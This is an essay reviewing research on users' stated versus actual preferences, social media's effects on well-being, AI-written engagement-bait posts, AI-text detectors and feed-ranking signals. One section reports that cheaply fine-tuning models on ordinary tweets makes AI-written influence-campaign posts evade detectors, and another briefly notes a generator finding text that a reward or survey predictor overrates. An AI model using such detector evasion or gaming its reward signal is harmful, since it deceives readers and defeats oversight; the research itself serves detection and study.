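Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of recommending content based on people's ideal preferences in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first had 898 people rate how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then trained models on these ratings to predict both preferences for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42.

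In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 articles and then received one recommendation from the remaining ten. The recommendation was the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, the one they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people in the first two groups for whom the two predicted articles differed. All of them read the recommended article, even if they had declined it, so the ratings don't come only from willing readers.

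| Outcome | Fitted to actual preference | Fitted to ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Found it enjoyable (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The recommender for actual preferences was more likely to offer a celebrity paternity scandal, while the one for ideals was more likely to offer personal finance tips. People chose the first kind of recommendation more often and enjoyed reading it more, so clicks were a good guide to enjoyment, but they felt less improved by it. Improvement here means the reader's own judgement a few minutes later, since the study didn't check whether the finance tips helped anyone's finances.

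Khambatta and colleagues suggest that companies would benefit too, but the evidence is weak. Willingness to use the service again rose by less than a fifth of a point, and the monthly payments were hypothetical. In their pilot study, almost half of the participants would have paid nothing. A company that sells advertising would probably notice the lost clicks before any benefit.

Both models in the experiment learned from survey answers, so it doesn't quite compare behaviour with opinion. The model of actual preferences also didn't separate the two options very sharply. In the training data, its choice scored only about 4 points out of 100 higher than the other model's on how much people actually wanted it, but about 15 points lower on how much they ideally wanted it. Serving people's ideals therefore meant giving up little of what they felt like reading. A large platform could predict what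 its users feel like reading much more precisely, and they might have to give up more.

The two preferences probably also conflict less often on an ordinary feed, because the researchers picked the ten articles according to how far people's actual and ideal preferences for them diverged. Even so, if the three groups were equally large, the best article was the same under both models for about 42% of people.

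What users consider ideal can also change within a day. In 13 design sessions for *SwitchTube* (2026), an experimental video app, YouTube users preferred a search page when they had something specific in mind and recommendations when they wanted to relax. A recommender that always offered finance tips would not suit users who wanted to relax, and one that learned from their late-night scrolling would not suit them when they were looking for something specific.

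### Limits that people set for themselves

People often say that they use social media too much. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that social media and smartphones rank among the top activities for which people think they have self-control problems. The experiment gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, and they usually couldn't override a limit immediately. According to the Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026), 89% used the tool although nobody required or paid them to, and those offered it reduced their app use significantly and persistently.

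A limit that someone sets in the morning on their evening scrolling is hard to dismiss as politeness, because a person content with that scrolling would have little reason to restrict it. Setting a limit is also behaviour, so anyone who infers what users want from behaviour has to explain why they would count the evening's taps but not the morning's limit.

The limits don't suggest that most use is unwanted, however. In their working paper on the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate from an economic model that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Brookings' *Digital addiction* puts the average excess at 48 minutes a day. The excess was under ten minutes for 22% of participants and more than an hour for 32%. A platform that treats time spent as a sign of enjoyment would misjudge the second group far more than the first. The limits can't show which posts filled the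 unwanted time.

### Quitting alone and quitting together

Even a person with perfect self-control may use a platform they wish didn't exist. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students knew that the researchers might later draw a random offer, which they would receive only if their answers implied that they would accept it. This gave them a reason to answer honestly, because a student who would accept $40 but asked for $60 would miss out on an offer of $50.

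The researchers then repeated the question, supposing that other participants at the university were also asked to quit. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants at their university, including themselves, to stop.

| Average value for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users need to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users need when others are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
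| What users would pay for everybody to quit | $24 | $6 |
| The same, averaged over users and non-users | $43 | $9 |

By the usual standard, TikTok is worth $55 a month to its average user on campus, because that is how much worse off they would be if they quit alone. Compared with a campus without TikTok, however, the average user is $24 a month worse off when everyone has it, and would be $79 worse off if they alone quit. Staying is therefore the sensible choice, and nobody could tell from usage data that the same user would pay for everyone to stop. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), the full study, finds that the platforms' effect on welfare is positive by the standard measure and negative once it includes the cost to people who don't use them.

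The result weakens the argument that users protect themselves by leaving, which assumes they have a reasonably good alternative. Each new user makes life without the app worse for non-users, so the platform can keep people without improving. When the researchers asked students why they stayed on platforms they wished did not exist, 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users gave fear of missing out as their main reason.

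About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the app in the payment question, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Perhaps some wanted the whole campus to take a month's break from TikTok, not give it up permanently. For Instagram, only 46% of users gave a negative value, so the average of $6 depends on a minority with stronger feelings. Only 5% of the students wished for a world without Maps, the comparison app, so they didn't dislike technology in general. But college students may care more than most people about what their friends are doing.

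The experiment also doesn't show that the posts were bad. A feed of posts that everyone loved could produce the same trap if missing them was painful enough. Changing what a text generator is rewarded for might have no effect on the trap.

### How people feel after they quit

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,743 American Facebook users in autumn 2018 and asked how much they would need to be paid to stop using Facebook for four weeks. The median answer was $100 and the mean was $180. Multiplying the mean by 172 million American users gives a total value of $31 billion for four weeks of Facebook.

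The researchers then randomly selected some of the people who had asked for less than $102 and paid them to leave Facebook. Quitting freed up an hour a day, and people spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, but they knew less about the news (−0.19). They also scored lower on an overall index of political polarisation (−0.16). About 80% agreed that the break had been good for them. Several weeks later, the group paid to quit was still using the Facebook app 22% less than the control group.

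After four weeks off Facebook, participants still wanted to be paid to stay off for another four. The price they asked had fallen by at most 14%, which would take $100 to $86, so not knowing what life is like without Facebook explains only a small part of its apparent value. Fear of missing out could explain some of the rest, because their friends were still on Facebook. Allcott and colleagues say it isn't clear whether the surveys or the prices should count for more. The results also exclude the 39% of recruits who had asked for $102 or more, and who may get more out of Facebook.

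*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later and much larger experiment, run with Meta before the 2020 election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid 27% of each group $150 to leave the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to leave for one week. At the end, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious.

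Leaving Facebook improved this emotional index by 0.060 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.03 to 0.09), and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, stressed that the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the change was equivalent to 3.8% of people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance, leaving Instagram had a larger effect on women aged 18 to 24 (0.111).

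The average effects were small partly because people switched to other apps. Those who left Facebook used it 37 minutes less a day but reduced their total time on phone apps by only nine minutes. Those who left Instagram spent essentially all of the freed time on other apps. The Instagram experiment therefore mostly compares Instagram with other apps, and would not detect any harm that Instagram shares with TikTok or YouTube.

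Newer research hasn't settled the size of the effect. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants. Cutting back reduced symptoms of depression by about 0.25 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.41. That is about four times the effect of leaving Facebook. The trials averaged about 150 people, enough to detect only effects of about a third of a standard deviation or more. Journals that prefer positive results would therefore publish mainly the large estimates. May and colleagues adjusted for this, but such adjustments are uncertain with ten trials. The effect may also be larger because cutting back on all social media does more than swapping one app for another.

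Not every trial of reduced social media use finds a benefit. In *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem*, young adults who were heavy users had no significant improvement in self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep or emotional well-being after cutting back. Liu, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Happier Without You?*, describe earlier research on breaks from social media as mixed. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe, so CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment* plans a worldwide trial after pilots with 894 people in three countries.

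Deactivation also removes friends' photographs, event invitations and local groups, as well as engagement-based ranking. Gauthier and colleagues, who changed only the ranking of X's feed, found no significant effect on well-being. The deactivation trials are reasonable evidence that Facebook makes the average participant slightly less happy, but weak evidence that text chosen for engagement is the reason.

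### Disagreements about facts and about a person's good

Several of these disagreements are factual, and more data could resolve them. Weak self-control seems to account for a substantial minority of use, though the share varies widely. People will often act on what they say they want even when it requires a sacrifice, judging by the limits they set and the sums they would pay, so it is a mistake to dismiss stated preferences. But defenders of behavioural measures are right that people tend to give socially respectable answers to broad survey questions, and that clicks predict enjoyment.

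Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the data. Readers in Khambatta and colleagues' study enjoyed one article more but felt better off after another. Which article someone favours depends on whether they think a good life consists of pleasant experiences or of living up to one's own ideals. Likewise, a person who is a little happier without Facebook but wants $86 to stay away may be making a mistake, or may care about things other than their mood, such as knowing the news or being there when a friend needs them.

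In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, both kinds of personal recommendation did better than random articles on every measure, from clicks to feeling better off. When the measures agree, as they might when a generator replaces a garbled subject line with a clear one, it doesn't matter much which theory of welfare is correct. A developer has to choose between theories when adding one more teasing question to the end of a message raises enjoyment but lowers the reader's later opinion of the time spent.

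None of these experiments asked people to judge text they knew a language model had written. A general survey about "AI-written posts" would have the same weakness as one about "misinformation", because respondents might picture spam even if the posts in their own feeds were harmless or useful. A better test would show two groups the same post, tell only one group that a model wrote it, and ask both whether they want more like it. If the informed group wanted it less, the reason could be prejudice against good writing or a reasonable wish to hear from a person, particularly when the post describes a bereavement or recommends a doctor. Likes on unlabelled posts can't reveal that wish, because the people liking them don't know a model wrote them.

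## Observation of AI-written posts made to win engagement

Reporters have interviewed people who say they earn money on X and Facebook with AI-written posts, and academics and AI-detection companies have tried to count such posts. This evidence comes from real platforms, unlike most of the training experiments, but nobody assigned the posts or the readers at random.

### Optimisation without retraining

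People who tune posts for engagement without training a model start with drafts that take little effort to produce. Steven Levy's 2026 column for WIRED, which Fast Feed reproduces, describes an X user called BIGBEN, who says he is a 21-year-old trader in Nigeria. He prompts Grok or ChatGPT when he needs a new story. In one of the resulting stories, a woman stands trial for stealing millions until her nine-year-old son proves that her husband framed her. Rob Cover, a professor at RMIT University in Australia, told Levy that such stories follow a fixed pattern, in which an innocent person suffers an injustice and the culprit is then publicly humiliated.

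The author then posts in bulk. In a promotional guide, Bolis promises 150 to 180 posts a week for a few hours' work and explains how to find viral posts to reuse and how to generate variations. Some accounts use automated tools to post hundreds of times a day, according to Gizmodo, because one post may earn a few cents and another hundreds of dollars.

Next, the author checks which posts did well. Facebook has a tool for this, which Meta says shows creators which posts earn the most and why. The author then asks the model for more posts like those, the platform pays for the views, and the cycle repeats.

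Suppose an author publishes 160 posts in a week, 40 in each of four styles, and the styles average 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 5,000 views per post, for a total of 320,000 views. If the author writes all 160 posts in the best style the next week and its average holds, the total rises to 800,000 without any change to the language model. This is close to best-of-n selection, with readers in place of the reward model, except that the platform's users may see all the losing drafts, which a developer would discard.

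Later posts in the best style may not match its average, however. If one post in that style had 150,000 views, the other 39 averaged only about 1,280, and the author is copying a lucky hit. The author would see the mistake in the next week's figures, but could not tell from them whether readers were glad they had read the story.

People who post AI-written content can also choose their audience for engagement. *Female MAGA Influencer Revealed To Be Male Med Student Using AI* (Charles, Latin Times) reports that a 22-year-old medical student in India invented Emily Hart, a conservative American nurse, after a chatbot advised him that generic content would fail. He also tried a liberal woman, but Democrats engaged less, which he attributed to their recognising AI slop. Shopifreaks' *Meta's creator program pays Indonesian accounts* (2026) summarises a *Guardian* investigation that included a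 woman in West Java who posts AI images and questions about Islam in groups built around the Australian politician Pauline Hanson and the American activist Charlie Kirk. She says she doesn't follow overseas politics. She finds groups through Facebook's recommendations and through chats where creators share tips on which groups pay best.

### What Facebook and X pay for

Facebook pays members of its invitation-only Content Monetization programme for "qualified views" of their videos, stories, photos and text posts. Repeat views and views shorter than five seconds don't count, according to Meta's *New tips to help you earn on Facebook Content Monetization* (2026). Reactions, comments and shares matter indirectly because they can help a post reach more people. Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026) reports that Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025, 35% more than the year before. Short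 videos earned 60% of that, which leaves about $1.2 billion for stories, photos and text.

X changed its scheme in September 2026. Under its *Original Content Rewards Program*, creators earn money when paying subscribers see their posts in the main feed with at least half of the post visible. Each subscriber counts once per post. Applicants need 500 verified followers and 500,000 views by verified users in 90 days, not counting views of replies. Replies still help indirectly, since X's ranking formula gives them weight. Neither company lists readers' later opinion of a post as a factor in pay.

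Meta and X both have rules against the crudest tactics. Meta discourages prompts such as "watch till the end" unless the ending is worth the wait, and X can remove creators who repeatedly ask for likes or replies. According to Brand Spur's *Rewarding Original Creators On Facebook* (2026), Meta also announced in March 2026 that accounts posting mainly unoriginal content could lose recommendations and pay. Because that rule targets copying, an invented story about a family quarrel could pass more easily than a stolen video.

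X goes further and refuses to pay for posts "created or posted using automated means", or for disinformation. It doesn't define "automated means". A bot that writes and posts by itself plainly breaks the rule, but it is less clear whether BIGBEN would break it by pasting a story he had asked ChatGPT to write.

### Claimed earnings and checked facts

Michelle (2026), in *Creator Says AI-Generated Facebook Posts Bring In $10K A Month*, reports on a man in Mississippi who uses AI to help create fictional Facebook posts meant to spark outrage. The article appeared in August in Black Enterprise, an American business magazine. The man claims to earn more than $10,000 a month. This could be checked on Facebook's dashboard, which shows a creator's qualified views and approximate earnings per 1,000 of them. At a hypothetical rate of 20 cents per 1,000, he would need 50 million qualified views a month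 to earn $10,000.

The sum isn't absurd. Roytburg (2026), in *One of X's most notorious ragebaiters explains*, reports that Robby Lefkowitz, a provocative poster on X, typically earns $3,000 to $10,000 a month. Lefkowitz told her that he stands by about 80% of his posts and means the rest to be more provocative. His example suggests that outrage can pay without AI, which mainly makes it easier to produce. But there are good reasons to doubt people who boast of large incomes from AI. Anyone selling a course or a guide has a motive to exaggerate, and Tom's Guide's *If this 22-year-old made $400,000 over the weekend, why can't I?* describes a wave of viral stories about AI fortunes and concludes that almost none are real.

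Outsiders can check an account's reach more easily than its owner's income. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) traced Britain Today, a Facebook page that spread AI-generated hate against Muslims, to a creator in Pakistan. The page had 192,000 followers and a matching Instagram account had 44,000. Meta deleted both after the reporters flagged them. But outsiders can't tell from a follower count how many followers are real people. In May 2025, X sued eight Vietnamese creators and 25 unnamed people, alleging that they had posted phony AI content and then used bots to comment on it. If the allegation is true, bots rather than readers produced some of the engagement on those posts.

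BIGBEN's stories belong to a genre that Levy considers fairly harmless compared with rage bait and misinformation. One opening post reached 1.5 million views in two days. Many people enjoy melodrama, but most of these authors present their stories as true, so a view doesn't show whether the reader wanted fiction or believed the trial was real.

### How common AI-written posts are

Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector, scanned more than a million posts between April and June 2026 through its extension for the Chrome browser. The Decoder gives the share of posts that it classified as fully AI-generated:

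| Platform | 50–250 words | More than 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

The sample consists of posts that people with an AI detector in their browser happened to read, and it leaves out posts under 50 words. A standard post on X has room for only about 50 words, so the X figures omit most ordinary posts.

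Originality.ai, a rival detector company, got a much higher figure for LinkedIn. Gillham (2026), who runs the company, reports in *LinkedIn AI Content Study* that it classified 81.2% of 5,000 posts from July 2026 as likely AI. The company searched for posts on nine topics and kept only those of at least 100 words, whereas Pangram's sample gives more weight to widely seen posts. Pangram also has a separate category for text that people wrote with AI help. PPC Land reports that 22.9% of long articles on X fell into that category, in addition to the 23.9% that were fully AI-generated. Both companies sell products that address the problem they studied, and neither figure describes LinkedIn as a whole.

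*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied a detector trained on social media text to about 2.4 million posts. Between January 2022 and October 2024, the share of posts flagged as AI-generated rose from 1.8% to 37.0% on Medium, from 2.1% to 39.0% on Quora, and from 1.3% to 2.5% on Reddit.

The starting points give a rough idea of the detector's false alarms, because few people can have been posting AI text ten months before the launch of ChatGPT. A standard formula corrects for both kinds of error:

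true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If all the posts flagged in January 2022 were false alarms, and the detector catches 90% of AI posts, the corrected share in October 2024 is about 40% for Medium and 1.3% for Reddit. The uncorrected figure is therefore slightly too low for Medium and nearly twice the corrected share for Reddit. Pangram claims a false alarm rate of 0.01%, which would have a negligible effect on either site's figure. Fritz AI's *Best AI Detectors for LinkedIn Posts* cites a test by University of Chicago researchers in which Pangram had the fewest false alarms of four detectors. That test used 1,992 human texts, too few to distinguish a rate of 0.01% from one of 0.1%.

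*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) applies a more elaborate correction to more than five million web pages, using several detectors and accounting for uncertainty in their error rates. It estimates that nearly 25% of pages contained some AI-generated text by August 2026. This is probably the most careful of the estimates, but it covers web pages in general. None of these studies measured Facebook, where many of the documented cases occurred.

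### Fine-tuned models that detectors miss

The correction works only if the detector's error rates on test data also hold for the posts it later judges. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, show how badly this assumption can fail. Their work at the National Research Council of Canada, funded by the Canadian Department of National Defence, was motivated by concern about influence campaigns that use AI to fake public support. They had GPT-4o and three other models write tweets on subjects such as abortion and Brexit, then fine-tuned each model on up to 2,000 ordinary tweets and had it write tweets again. Fine-tuning cost between three cents and $26 and took at most three hours.

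GPTZero, a commercial detector, correctly classified 94.5% of tweets in an equal mix of human tweets and tweets from the ordinary GPT-4o. When the AI tweets came from the fine-tuned GPT-4o instead, its accuracy fell to 49.4%, which means it flagged AI tweets about as often as human ones. A detector that the researchers trained on the fine-tuned model's own output was 71.6% accurate, but outsiders would rarely have that output to train on. Human judges were right 53.9% of the time, little better than guessing.

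If 200 of 1,000 posts come from ordinary models and 100 from fine-tuned ones, a detector that catches 90% of the first group and flags 1% of everything else will flag 188 posts. The correction formula turns this into an estimate that 20% of the posts are AI-written. This is below the true share of 30% because the formula adjusts for the detector's usual error rates but not for its failure to detect posts from fine-tuned models.

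No one knows how many authors fine-tune their models. BIGBEN's method needs only a prompt, and the experiment used models from 2024 and very short texts, which are the hardest to classify. The researchers trained their models to write like people on Twitter, not to evade detectors. Somebody who fine-tuned a model on successful human posts to win more likes would probably make its posts somewhat harder to detect too, even without trying to. Surveys may therefore be most likely to miss the most heavily optimised posts.

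### How AI-written posts perform

On LinkedIn, posts that Originality.ai judged likely to be AI-written got 45% less engagement than the others, according to the blog Live in the Future. The company's study covered 8,795 posts from January 2018 to October 2024, according to PPC Land. Most of the AI posts must date from the last two years. If engagement per post fell across LinkedIn for another reason, the drop would look like an effect of AI writing unless the comparison accounted for posting dates.

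A 45% engagement penalty on each AI post wouldn't discourage an author who cares about total engagement, because two AI posts would still get 10% more than one human post, and the model can write both in seconds.

In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) collected comments from 51 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024 and kept the nine million that were long enough to classify. They counted a comment as AI-written only if a detector gave that a probability of at least 99%. By this strict standard, AI comments were rare. Their monthly share peaked at 8.5% in a community for teenagers, never exceeded 1.3% in the politics community, and was minimal in communities devoted to suicide and mental health.

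For each community and month, the researchers compared the AI comments with 1,000 random samples of human ones by upvotes minus downvotes, which measures approval at a glance. AI comments generally scored about as well as human comments, and in a few cases better. Comparing within a community and month removes much of the problem with the LinkedIn figure, but it doesn't account for who wrote the comments or how early they appeared in a thread. Any AI comments that the detector missed also counted as human, and these may have been the most natural-sounding ones.

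These comparisons can't show what would have happened if the same person had written the same comment without AI. The counts also don't show how much of the AI text exists because platforms pay for views. People post on LinkedIn to impress employers and customers, and would use AI for that without being paid. Meta could measure the effect of its payments by inviting some creators to its programme at random and comparing what invited and uninvited creators then wrote.

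### An experiment with AI writing aids

Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) used random assignment in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*. They built a discussion site resembling Reddit and divided 680 Americans into groups of five. Each group discussed three subjects for ten minutes each: cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four GPT-4o tools: a chat assistant, conversation starters, feedback on drafts, or ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral.

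| AI aid | Comment length | Perceived quality of others' comments | Ratings of replies to one's own comments | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | Higher | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Conversation starters | Higher | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Feedback on drafts | Higher | No clear change | Lower | Higher |
| Ready-made replies | Higher | No clear change | Slightly higher | Higher |

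With the chat assistant, average comment length rose from about 19 words to 29. Conversation starters also spread participation more evenly within groups and made comments more likely to get a reply. A platform that counted words or replies would have judged the conversation starters a success, but participants found the comments less informative. Because this was the participants' own judgement, it is direct evidence of a welfare gap in text written with AI help, although nobody had trained the aids to win engagement.

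Poor AI prose can't be the whole explanation, because only 13% to 16% of final comments in the chat groups overlapped directly with the assistant's text. Møller and colleagues also report that discussion deteriorated after AI entered a thread, even among people who weren't using it. Suspicion may have contributed, since people may rate the same sentence lower if they suspect a machine wrote it. Participants with an AI aid believed that around 40% of the others were using AI, compared with 14% in the groups without one. The smaller differences deserve some caution because the 680 participants made up only 136 groups, about 27 per condition. People in the same group read the same thread, so their ratings aren't independent.

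Participants nevertheless valued the aids for ideas and clarification, especially when they felt "lost for words". Of the 58 who commented on the chat assistant, 12 said it helped with unfamiliar subjects. On average, participants in all four groups said they would probably use such a tool on a real platform. But many found the AI's suggestions generic and wanted them to sound more like their own writing.

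AI may help most when people have something to say but can't easily say it. Dawkins and colleagues say it can help people write clearly in a language they don't know well, though their experiment didn't test this. Hari Srinivasan, LinkedIn's chief product officer, said that many people use AI to refine their thoughts, Fortune (2026) reported. At the time, LinkedIn was blocking hundreds of thousands of automated comments a day. A detector may label an engineer's AI-corrected English the same way as an invented courtroom drama. Dawkins and colleagues also warn that detectors may raise more false alarms for people with different language skills, so some second-language writers could have their posts flagged even when they wrote every word themselves.

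## Design choices in what feeds measure and reward

Authors who use AI to win views, such as BIGBEN, copy whatever the feed promotes. A platform can therefore influence what they publish by changing what its ranking formula measures and rewards, without changing any language model. The published tests of such changes record how readers responded, but not whether authors or their AI tools began to write differently.

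Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected much of the evidence at a day-long workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute. Some of their findings come from leaked Facebook documents. Others are remarks about unnamed platforms, so outsiders can't check them.

### Predicting survey answers

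A platform can ask a random sample of users about a post they have just seen, train a model on the answers, and add the predicted answer to the ranking formula for everyone else. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube explains that it asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". It keeps some answers out of the training data to check the model's predictions against them.

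Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a much newer system for short videos. Facebook asks randomly chosen users to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. A small model learns to predict a yes-or-no version of the answer, partly from the main ranking system's engagement predictions. When the new model identified a match, it was right 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for Facebook's older rules of thumb. Facebook gives videos with a high predicted match a modest boost and moves those with a low one down.

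In Meta's A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Retention also improved, but Meta doesn't say by how much. The test is good evidence that a platform can use survey answers without losing activity.

The improved rating is weaker evidence that users were better off, because the model had learned to predict that same rating. OpenAI's reliance on thumbs-ups in both training and evaluation has the same flaw. The question was also about users' interests, and someone may agree that a video about a celebrity divorce matches their interests and still regret watching it.

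A model that predicts survey answers is also a proxy, and often a rough one. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with actual answers. If predictions and answers are normally distributed, the post with the highest prediction out of 16 would have an actual rating averaging 0.35 standard deviations above the mean (0.2 × 1.77), compared with 1.77 for a perfect predictor.

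The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose that 1,000 people see a survey about a video that 600 of them liked and 400 disliked. If 4% of the first group and 2% of the second reply, the platform gets 24 favourable answers and eight unfavourable ones, and concludes that 75% of people liked the video when only 60% did. Meta weights its answers to correct for such bias, but it can only weight by what it knows about its users. If the two groups have the same ages, locations and viewing habits, weighting by those traits won't recover the true figure. Meta still lists survey bias as a problem it has to reduce.

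The wording of survey questions also matters. Several workshop participants said that people rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube has tried a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with most options at the favourable end. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey served partly to justify demotions Facebook already wanted to make.

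Authors can't fill a survey of random viewers with fake answers as easily as they can inflate likes. They can still write for the moment when the survey question appears, for instance by putting an uplifting ending on a dull story. A generator trained to raise predicted survey ratings could also find text that the predictor overrates, as Meta's advertising model did with its reward model.

Better predictions wouldn't remove every problem. YouTube gives the example of a viewer who is very satisfied with a video claiming the Earth is flat, and in Milli and colleagues' study, ranking by stated preference mostly removed attacks on the reader's own side. But in a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, adding predicted survey answers about whether a post was "worth your time" to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%.

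Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using surveys about individual posts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says their use as ranking signals is "far from pervasive", perhaps because smaller platforms get too few responses to train a good predictor.

### Quality scores and negative feedback

A quality score rates a post regardless of who is reading it. Human raters score a sample, and classifiers learn from their ratings to score the rest. YouTube's raters consider, among other things, whether a video delivers what it promises and what expertise its subject requires. In 2019 the company began to demote "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. American viewers then spent 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

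Quality and popularity can diverge most among the posts that reach the most people. An internal Facebook analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that posts with very high reach, especially those in the top 1% or 2%, were more likely than average to strike users as "bad for the world". YouTube says it has seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average. Both could be true, since a few sensational posts can reach a very large audience while most similar posts reach few people.

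Ordinary users give negative feedback, such as hiding a post, but they do so rarely. Facebook's negative reactions get about 0.5% as much use as its positive ones. In 2022 Facebook trained a model to predict dislikes from such feedback and used it in ranking. Survey scores rose by 3.3% for whether posts were worth people's time and by 4.3% for whether they led to useful political discussions, while inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%. This is more convincing than the Reels result in one respect, because the surveys measured something the model hadn't been trained to predict.

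X penalizes posts heavily for predicted negative feedback. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the public code from December 2026, a predicted "not interested" now has a weight of −55.72, compared with 0.708 for a like. A 1% chance of "not interested" therefore lowers a post's score by 0.56 points, enough to cancel a 79% chance of a like.

X has also begun labelling posts that push people to reply. Labelled posts are meant to get no points for predicted replies, though Mick couldn't confirm that this step was active. X has built but not switched on another measure, called "negativity", which would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they get more than seven reposts per 100 likes. Rathje and Van Bavel describe a similar finding, that hostile tweets got fewer likes per retweet.

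Each of these rules gives authors a new target. A post with ten reposts and 100 likes would exceed the limit of seven reposts per 100 likes, but with 143 likes it would be within the limit, so its author would have a reason to beg for likes. Users can also misuse negative feedback against people they oppose. A 2019 study found Twitter users reporting and hiding posts to help their own accounts or causes. Some platforms therefore limit how much these signals count, or give more weight to users whose past reports proved reliable.

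### Tests that last for months or years

Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after an A/B test of one or two weeks. A holdout test runs for much longer, withholding the change from a random group of users while everyone else gets it. Early and late results can point in opposite directions, as Cunningham and colleagues and YouTube report:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
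| YouTube adds watch time to a system based on clicks | Views fall by 20% | Retention rises |
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time is down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time is above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook removes several quality scores for some users | Impressions are up about 0.4% after one month | Those users are less active after two years |

A company that looked only at the early results would probably have kept the clickbait in all three cases. In the Facebook test, removing the scores that penalized clickbait and ad-heavy pages had the biggest impact. A plausible explanation is that people click on disappointing links for a while before they learn to ignore them or start opening the app less often.

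Long tests are hard to run because changes in retention are small. Suppose half of a platform's users return in a given week and a ranking change would raise this to 50.1%. The platform would need nearly four million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It also has to leave millions of people on an outdated feed, and by the end it may have made so many other changes that the result no longer applies to the feed everyone else uses.

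Facebook also compared its 2018 "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a holdout group and found that 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. Like shorter A/B tests, the comparison misses any effect the ranking had on both groups by changing what authors wrote.

A team judged on retention can also raise it by sending more notifications or by making people afraid of losing a streak of daily visits.

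### Separating habit from value in return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues try to extract more from return visits than a count. Agarwal and colleagues assume that every session makes another visit more likely for a while, through two effects that fade at different speeds:

visit rate = base rate + Σ (a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

The sum runs over past sessions, and s is the time since each one. The first term is the pull of impulse, where a₁ depends on how moreish the session was. The second is the pull of value, where a₂ depends on how useful it was. Impulse fades faster, so β₁ is larger than β₂.

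In Agarwal and colleagues' simulations, β₁ is usually 4 and β₂ is 1. If a session is equally moreish and useful, impulse is four times as strong as value immediately afterwards, but one unit of time later value is five times as strong as impulse. A user who reopens the app after two minutes may be acting on either, while later returns are better evidence that the session was worthwhile. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, with enough data one could determine how much each kind of content contributes to impulse and to value.

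In their simulations, recommending content by estimated value gave users the highest utility available. Recommending by a mixture of value and moreishness gave them only about half as much, even when the two conflicted only slightly. The experiment included no real users, so it doesn't estimate how much engagement a platform would lose by using the method.

The method also needs a lot of data. In one simulation, Agarwal and colleagues used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each to learn about a single user. A person who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. A platform could pool similar users, as the paper suggests, but it would then learn less about each one.

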